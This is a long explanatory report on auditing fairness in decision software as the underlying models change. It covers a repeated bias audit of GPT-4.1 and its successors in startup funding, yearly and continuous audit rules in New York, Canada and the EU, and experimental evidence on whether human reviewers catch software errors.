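In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered elite founders €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size (*d*) was 0.47. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would be offered more than a randomly chosen non-elite founder about 63 per cent of the time.

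A year later, of the four models from the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which includes a date and refers to a version that OpenAI offers as fixed. Facchini sent it identical prompts. The premium for elite founders had fallen to €12,966, or *d* = 0.37. The advantage that founders with French names had over founders with white American names in 2025 (*d* = 0.30) had disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States had shrunk by 60 per cent, and the penalty for having studied in Britain by 79 per cent. A joint test of nine such effects gave *p* = 0.005, which means that if nothing had changed, an overall difference this large would occur about five times in 1,000. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the elite premium was almost unchanged at *d* = 0.38.

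The evidence about any one effect is weaker. The study made 5,400 calls but used only 36 names, and a model may react oddly to a particular name, so the calls are not all independent evidence. The strictest test treated the names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects at once. None of the nine changes passed it, and the corrected *p* for the elite premium was 0.585. The overall pattern changed, but the results do not show which effects changed. A separate test ruled out a change in the elite premium as large as 0.20.

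Facchini could not identify the cause either. OpenAI says in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's answers. The company could also have put a different model behind the same name. The answers look the same in both cases, and the 2025 records do not include the server's report of which model replied. The study also covers only one kind of task, and Facchini developed the theory behind it after collecting the first two rounds of data.

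The other three models from 2025 could not be retested. Their makers had retired two of them, and the platform that hosted the third had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used. Each company offered a successor, and all four successors, including OpenAI's, differed from the original in their overall pattern of effects. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and among the founders it funded, the elite ones got €30,435 more. With the 2026 model, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts, because the 2025 audit had found the largest difference in money there, would have reported a large improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

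Changes in *d* can mislead too. Between Mistral's older and newer models, *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51, which looks like a doubling of the bias, but the gap in euros fell slightly, from €24,084 to €19,691. The newer model's amounts varied much less, so a similar gap was larger relative to the spread. In three of the four pairs, including Mistral's, the two models were also tested a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of time. Facchini tested only OpenAI's pair on the same day.

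The direction of the bias was far more stable than its size. Elite founders came out ahead in all 16 runs of the original pitch, with *d* ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. When six models judged six different pitches, this advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from one OpenAI model. Facchini concludes that regulators should audit whole families of models instead of single ones. Regulators would then know what to look for in the next model, but a city could not use these audits to check whether its own system keeps within a five-point limit today, because that depends on the size of the gap.

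Suppliers promise customers between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice, the supplier gave three months' notice although its policy stated six. One was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Google disclosed its October replacement in a list of changes on its website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would not have known.

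### Auditing a model that will change

An owner who plans an update could tell the auditor beforehand what the new model might be. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study mathematically what an auditor can then promise. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the set of models the owner may switch to. She has to estimate a property of the current model, such as the gap in flag rates, and work out which possible replacements would preserve it.

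In a weak audit, the auditor needs to find just one replacement model with the same gap, within a chosen margin of error and with a chosen probability of being right. In a strong audit, she must identify exactly which replacements preserve the gap. The owner could then switch among the approved models without another audit.

Both tasks are possible whenever the set of replacements is finite. A standard statistical bound, which is simpler than the ones Ajarra and Basu derive, shows why. To estimate one group's flag rate for *k* models at once, each to within a margin *ε* and with a total risk of error *δ*, it is enough to have

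$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

files from that group. With a margin of 2 percentage points and a 5 per cent risk, one model needs about 4,600 files. A thousand models need about 13,200, less than three times as many, because the auditor can run the same files through all of them.

The result is less encouraging for very flexible models, because some infinite sets of models can reproduce any pattern of yes and no answers, however many files the auditor examines. Ajarra and Basu prove that a strong audit of such a set is impossible, and that some infinite sets do not allow even a weak one. An auditor can therefore use a statement from the owner such as "we may adjust the threshold or drop any of these ten inputs", but not one such as "we may switch to any neural network".

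Earlier theorists proposed a stricter safeguard, which required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of audit files. Ajarra and Basu object that this set would have to be so large that almost no real change would be possible. Their approach is more practical, but it depends on the owner disclosing the options honestly. It does not protect against a supplier that replaces a model unannounced. If the claimants change, a model that the auditor approved on last year's files may also no longer have the same gap.

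### Misleading comparisons before and after an update

A sensible way to check whether an update has widened or narrowed the gap between groups is to run the old and new models on the same recent cases and compare their gaps. Ceross and Zhu tested this method in simulations, where they knew the right answer, and found that it can give the wrong one even when the auditor makes no mistake.

In one of their examples, the old model has the same rate of correct detections, 50 per cent, in both groups. The new model has 50 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other, so the gap has grown by five points. The auditor has 500 cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger. By chance, the old model's measured rates will differ a little, sometimes in favour of one group and sometimes the other. The standard error of that difference is

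$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. If the auditor records only the size of the gap and ignores its direction, these accidents do not cancel out. On average she will measure a gap of about two points in a model that has none. The new model's gap is large enough for chance to add almost nothing to it. She therefore subtracts two points too many, and on average an increase of five points looks like an increase of three.

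Repeating the comparison in ten periods and averaging the results reduces the random variation in her estimates by about two thirds, but they still cluster around the wrong number, three.

Other errors reverse the conclusion. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and used two standard methods to calculate the margin of uncertainty around each estimate from the same data. The first method gave 78 correct verdicts and three wrong ones, and the rest of the audits were inconclusive. The second gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones. Thirteen of those 43 were findings that the gap had narrowed when it had not, or had narrowed too little to count. An office that prefers the second method because it gives more answers will also get more false reassurance.

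An inspection result also depends on the population it describes. Ceross and Zhu compared the gap in false positive rates between black and white people under an updated and an unchanged model, using American census records from 29 states. The update narrowed the gap by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. Even when records counted equally and the gap narrowed, the false positive rate for black people was 0.56 points higher than under the unchanged model.

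The auditor can avoid much of this by reporting each group's rate before and after the update and recording which group is worse off. In the five-point example, the signed difference is right on average. She should also decide in advance how large a change must be to count.

### What an interval costs

Suppose a fault begins at a random time, inspections come every *T* months, and each one independently finds the fault with probability *p*. On average, the office waits *T*/2 months for the next inspection. It takes 1/*p* inspections on average to find the fault, so there are (1/*p* − 1) further waits of *T* months each. The mean delay is

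$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A yearly inspection that detects a fault half the time takes an average of 12 × 1.5 = 18 months to find it. A much cruder monthly inspection, which detects the fault only one time in five, takes an average of 4.5 months. If the fault causes 20 wrong flags a month, an average of 360 accumulate before the yearly inspection finds it, compared with 90 for the monthly one.

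Even a perfect yearly inspection would have a mean delay of six months, because a fault goes undetected until the next inspection. The monthly check remains better than the original yearly one as long as it finds the fault more than about 5.4 per cent of the time. This is a strong argument for frequent, cheap checks, but it assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the monthly check compares only men and women, it will never find a fault that affects disabled people, however often the office runs it. A check with an average *p* of 0.2 might find half of all possible faults fairly quickly and the other half never.

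Frequent checks also raise more false alarms, as testing many standards at once does. The office needs someone to follow up the alarms, or the staff will learn to ignore them. A monthly check also finds less than a yearly one, partly because it covers fewer cases. Facchini calculated that with 5,400 calls in each round, the study had a good chance of detecting a change in the elite premium only if *d* moved by at least 0.10.

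The office could also inspect whenever the system changes. Suppose half of all faults arrive with a change that the office knows about, and an immediate inspection finds half of those. A quarter of all faults are then found at once, and the rest wait for the yearly inspection. The mean delay falls from 18 months to 13.5, and the number of wrong flags from 360 to 270. This helps, but the extra inspections don't address faults that begin when the claimants change or when a supplier changes the system without telling the office.

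In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) propose that auditors decide at the end of each audit what should trigger the next one, which could be a date or an event such as using the system in a new social setting. They also think machine learning audits should be continuous because developers change these systems so often. Existing laws combine these approaches in different ways.

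### New York's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools at a fixed interval of one year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result.

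The year runs from the date of the audit, even if the tool changes in the meantime. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and tried to compare the results over time. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a different impact ratio in the second year meant that the tool had changed. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but this date was missing from 86 per cent of the audits. Some employers also erased the earlier result by posting the new audit at the same web address.

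Many employers seem not to have repeated the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or hidden the new report deep in their websites, so the missing reports do not prove that they broke the law. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the researchers found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

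A newer audit report may still rely on old data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. When there was too little historical data, auditors could use test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Repeating such an audit every year would not show whether the tool had drifted.

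Enforcement has been weak. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The New York State Comptroller then examined what the responsible city agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had done between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the Comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters of them never reached the agency.

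If the agency reviewed the audits once a year and kept finding one problem in 17, it would take an average of 16.5 years, or 198 months, to find a given problem. This is only an illustration, because the 17 problems were potential ones and some kinds are surely easier to spot. Still, it shows how little a yearly deadline achieves when hardly anyone checks what employers submit.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. According to DLA Piper, fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The agency also has a new commissioner and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, predicts that the agency's enforcement in general will be more aggressive and sophisticated. Stricter enforcement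 would make employers more likely to do their yearly audits on time, but the law would still not require a new audit when a supplier changes the model.

### Canada's schedule and Europe's lifetime monitoring

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before launching a system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards the department must apply. The department must review and update it on a schedule, and also when the system's functions or scope change.

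This covers more causes of expiry than New York's law does. The trigger applies to changes the department itself makes, and the directive's scheduled monitoring of outcomes can reveal that the claimants or the meaning of their data have changed. But each department chooses its own monitoring schedule, and by the formula above, that choice could mean a delay of months or of years.

The directive's requirement to keep every released version of proprietary software also helps, because the department can run last year's files through the old and new versions and compare the results. A department cannot do this with a language model that runs only on the supplier's computers. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, a customer who used it through OpenAI cannot repeat an earlier audit, even to check whether the auditor made a mistake.

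The EU's AI Act comes closest to continuous inspection. Article 72 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or decisions about public benefits, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system must also go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the supplier planned and described in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles Ajarra and Basu's proposal that an auditor approve a set of updates in advance.

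Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. There is therefore little experience so far of how well the monitoring works.

The company that sells the system must monitor it, but the benefits office holds the investigation results and appeal rulings. Unless the office shares these, the company can track scores and flags but cannot find out whether they were right. The Act allows for data from customers, so a city could specify in its contract what it will send and how often.

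The company may not fully control its own product either. If it has built a benefits tool on a rented language model, it must monitor the tool while another company decides when the model changes. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for such changes, and proposes requiring suppliers to announce them and name the exact version in every response. Without such a rule, the company can still score the same test files every day, which would often show within a day or two that the model had been replaced. It would then have to repeat the fairness audit to learn how the change had affected claimants.

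## Whether people who review decisions catch the errors

An office keeps sending out decisions while nobody notices that its model has changed. A claimant's last protection may be the staff member who reviews her file before her payment stops. Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere rely heavily on these reviewers. Researchers can measure whether reviewers catch the errors, and the results depend a great deal on what information the reviewers have that the software lacks.

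### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still contest the decision with a human.

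The word "solely" might let an office take a decision outside the article by having a clerk sign it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow the software could not defend itself by saying that staff were involved. The office that scored the cleaner has a better case, because its investigator went to the flat and judged what was there, although wrongly.

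Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The organisation that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the National Law Review, these duties apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and a system may count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

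The United Kingdom now allows more automated decisions. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, changing a general ban with narrow exceptions into a general permission with safeguards. A company may now rely on its own "legitimate interests" to automate a significant decision, which EU law does not allow. The law firm Mills & Reeve (2026) notes in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* that the company must tell people about the decision and give them a way to obtain a human review.

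These rules apply when a decision has no meaningful human involvement, so how "meaningful" is defined matters as much in Britain as how "solely" is defined in the EU. In Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, lawyers advise employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, in mid-November the ICO still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

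Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stricter safeguards, though its recommendations do not bind the government. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a summary of the committee's September 2026 report, says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee also recommends giving people enough information to challenge a decision effectively, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation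 Of AI*. The ICO had told the committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy insurmountable under current law.

### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for leaving people out of decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The authority also found that Uber told them too little about how it made these decisions.

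The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL, the French regulator, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has ended the practices and appealed the fine.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Even if the fine survives the appeal, it settles only the simplest case, in which nobody looked at a deactivation. A regulator can establish that fairly easily, but it is harder to show that someone looked without thinking. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 tries to cover this harder case by requiring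 that reviewers have real authority to overrule an algorithm and use that authority when they should. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when companies may automate decisions instead of giving individuals a right.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the files before signing the rejections, so their review provided little check on the software.

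### Green's charge of false security

Legislators rarely ask whether reviewers can do what the law expects of them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm when it produces a result. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Under others, officials must keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" review. A Washington State law, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

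Green found that these policy documents rarely cite evidence that oversight works. The research they do mention is usually about automation bias. He reads the research as showing that people cannot reliably perform any of the tasks these policies give them.

Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the promise seems to address the objections. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result. Oversight then gives a false sense of security and leaves the algorithm's faults in place. Green would require agencies to prove in advance that both the algorithm and the oversight work.

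This second charge is harder to test than the first, since nobody can observe what an agency would have done if it couldn't add a reviewer. But the pattern he describes is easy to recognise. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* reports that London councils increasingly name an officer as the "human in the loop" for an AI system, to check and correct its output. Residents can't tell from that job title how many of the system's errors the officer finds.

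### What a reviewer can add

The first argument for review is that people can find facts the software never received. The cleaner missed three appointments, but her file does not record that her employer changed her shifts at short notice. A reviewer who phones her can find this out in two minutes. A better model could not have supplied this information, because nobody had recorded it. A reviewer who only reads the fields the software used loses this advantage.

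Officials can also make exceptions. Green, despite his conclusions, explains why societies want them to. Public policies contain vague and conflicting goals, rules cannot anticipate every situation, and people expect the state to respond to their circumstances. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because her child was in hospital. The software may correctly find that she broke the rule, and a decent official may still excuse her. An experiment that counted departures from the rule as errors would count the official's decision as one.

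The remaining argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible. An official who knows she must answer for a decision may take more care, and the claimant has somebody to argue with. But holding an official responsible is fair only if she had the time and information to decide differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has compared operators who hardly control a system to the crumple zone of a car, because they absorb the blame when it fails.

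Human review can serve a purpose even if it doesn't reduce errors. Crick cites legal scholars who list several roles for the human in such systems, including correcting mistakes, justifying decisions and slowing a process down. A city that wants its reviewers to show mercy should put that in writing and give them the power to do so. But if the city tells claimants that review makes decisions more accurate, experiments can test that claim.

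### What the experiments found

Several experiments support Green's scepticism. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 students make predictions with a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some students had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Students chose the algorithm about two thirds of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst, and the decisions became less accurate overall. The students had no expertise and no extra information about the cases, so the study is better evidence of how an override button reassures people than of how a trained investigator would perform.

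*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The professionals chose between candidates for a job or a loan with advice from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated by gender, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

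A preference for men is hard to see in one pair of candidates, so it is unsurprising that the reviewers missed the bias. This is a good reason to check for discrimination through input-output inspection rather than expect case reviewers to notice it.

Medical studies can test reviewers on individual cases with known answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced were correct 46 per cent of the time.

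People can still be misled by errors in advice after being trained to evaluate it critically. In a randomised trial from 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, while the others, whose advice had no planted errors, scored about 85 per cent.

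Other field evidence is more favourable to review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and software shows them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the scores to be wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers had not been told about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could notice when a score seemed strange because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

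A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a pretrial risk score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that showing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that following the score without a judge would have made them worse. For a court that already has such a score, this is evidence for keeping the judge and a reason to question what purpose the score serves.

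The largest recent trial covered more than 100,000 women screened for breast cancer in Sweden. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms and one read the rest, which reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. According to the final results, published in 2026, screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent with the usual two readers, with no increase in false alarms. The trial shows that people and software can work well together, but not how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught, because no group of women had a decision from software alone.

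*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps to explain the mixed results. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when they were less accurate. The Allegheny workers probably helped because they knew things the score left out. As software improves, fewer reviewers will be more accurate than it, unless their work gives them facts that it lacks.

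### Why people miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation, as when an investigator treats an honest claimant as a suspect because the software flagged her. A reviewer may also fail to act because the software flagged nothing, and benefits offices rarely discover this second kind of mistake.

Deferring to software is often sensible. If the software is right 96 per cent of the time and a reviewer working alone would be right 90 per cent of the time, she will make fewer mistakes by agreeing with it unless she has a specific reason to doubt it. But agreeing becomes a habit, and she stops looking for such reasons.

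Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained one, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of them. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. Someone reviewing software that is wrong once in 25 cases spends most of her day confirming correct decisions, and she comes to expect that the next one will be correct too.

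Workload limits how thoroughly a reviewer can check a recommendation. If a city has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files, 220 days a year, they have 6,600 hours in total, or about 20 minutes for each of 20,000 recommendations. That is enough time to make a phone call. If the city decides that the software justifies cutting the team to two, they have about eight minutes for each. They may still be able to read the file, but they can no longer collect the facts that made their review useful.

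Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators have to watch a process that almost never goes wrong, but even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. When the process does go wrong, they have to take over at once, in an unusual situation, with skills they have hardly used. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

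Unlike an operator in a chemical plant, a reviewer in a benefits office can usually put a file aside until the next day. She does not have to call on her skills within seconds, but she still needs to have kept them.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Colonoscopy provides one of the few direct measurements of skill after people have worked with AI. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more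 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the doctors started using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

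The study was observational and did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have been at lower risk than those in the first. The centres also did more examinations, 1,382 in the second period (734 of them with AI) compared with 795 in the first, and doctors in a hurry find less. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without it in the first period. Since such software usually increases detection in trials, that figure suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The drop might still be partly a loss of skill, but the study doesn't show how much, or whether the skill would return after a few weeks without the software.

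Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Most still had their instrument-scanning and hand-control skills, though these were somewhat rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. These tasks are closer to what a case reviewer does. The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it too is only suggestive evidence of decline.

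These studies make lost skill a reasonable worry, but they don't establish how large any loss is. An office can check whether its own reviewers are getting worse before there is better research on doctors. It can have them decide 50 old claims a year without seeing the software's recommendation.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the city's software recommends a decision on each of 20,000 claims and is wrong in 4 per cent of them. Reviewers look at every recommendation, catch 30 per cent of the errors and overturn 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. The 30 per cent figure lies between the rates of the least and most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

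| | Software wrong | Software right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 800 | 19,200 |
| Overturned by reviewers | 240 | 384 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 560 | 384 |

Review raises the total number of wrong decisions from 800 to 944, even though the reviewers leave 98 per cent of the correct recommendations alone. There are 24 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so mistakenly overriding 2 per cent of the correct ones adds more errors than the reviewers remove by catching a much larger share of the wrong ones.

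In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only when

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w$$

If the software is wrong in 4 per cent of cases and reviewers overturn 2 per cent of its correct recommendations, they must catch more than 48 per cent of its errors to reduce the total. If they catch only 30 per cent, they must overturn less than 1.25 per cent of the correct recommendations. Reviewers can more easily improve software that makes more errors. Suppose they catch 30 per cent of errors and overturn 2 per cent of correct recommendations. In 20,000 cases, if the software were wrong 20 per cent of the time, they would remove 1,200 errors and add 320. If it were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, they would add 396 errors, so the total would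 rise even if they caught all 200 of the software's errors.

The city's reviewers overturned 624 recommendations, but only 38 per cent of those overrides were correct. Counting overrides would therefore mislead the city, because a reviewer can appear to take the job seriously while making the wrong changes.

The errors may also differ in seriousness. Suppose all 240 catches restored benefits to people entitled to them, and all 384 mistakes gave benefits to people who were not. A city that considers a wrongful refusal more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment should keep the reviewers. If the reviewers had instead made all 384 mistakes by cutting off entitled people whom the software would have paid, the city would have a strong reason to end the reviews.

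### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

A city usually doesn't know its reviewers' two rates. It has a record of their overrides, but an error they miss looks the same as a correct decision. Airports face the same problem with baggage screening, so their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test, and the airport learns how often screeners miss them.

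A benefits office could test its reviewers with old claims whose right answer it has established, for example through a thorough investigation. It would change the names, attach a wrong recommendation to each claim and mix 200 of these files into the year's 20,000. If reviewers catch 60, their catch rate is 30 per cent, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The office must withdraw the planted files before anyone sends a letter or stops a payment.

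Measuring wrongful overrides this way would take many more files. Among 200 planted files with correct recommendations, a rate of 2 per cent would produce four overrides on average, but chance could easily make it one or eight. Having experts re-examine the real overrides takes less work. If they find that 384 of the 624 were wrong, the office can calculate its rate of wrongful overrides.

It can then estimate something it could not observe at all, the number of errors in the software's own recommendations. Reviewers correctly overturned 240 real recommendations, and the planted files show that they catch about 30 per cent of errors. The total is therefore about

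$$\frac{240}{0.30} = 800$$

Because the catch rate is uncertain, the true figure could be from about 660 to 1,010. That range is still a far better estimate than the 240 the office would otherwise report.

The test works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the office plants absurd recommendations, reviewers will catch most of them, and the test will overstate how many real errors they catch. Errors found on appeal are also a poor choice, because people appeal when they can see that something is wrong. The office shouldn't plant too many errors either. Two hundred would raise the share of wrong files from 4 to about 5 per cent, which hardly changes the task, but two thousand would make errors common enough for reviewers to become more alert than usual. The office also can't use the results to rank individual reviewers, because with 40 planted errors each, a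 reviewer's score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Changes to training, time and authority

The evidence that general training in how AI works helps reviewers is weak, as the doctors in Pakistan showed, but practice with actual failures has better support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Those who experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though their checks were still incomplete. An office could give reviewers this kind of practice by planting test cases and telling them what they missed.

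More time can help people move away from a wrong suggestion. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people who had longer to decide were less anchored to an AI's answer, and proposed giving them the most time when the AI is least certain. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that interrupt quick agreement, such as making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. A benefits office could hide the score until the reviewer has written down a provisional view, but it would need to allow extra time for each review.

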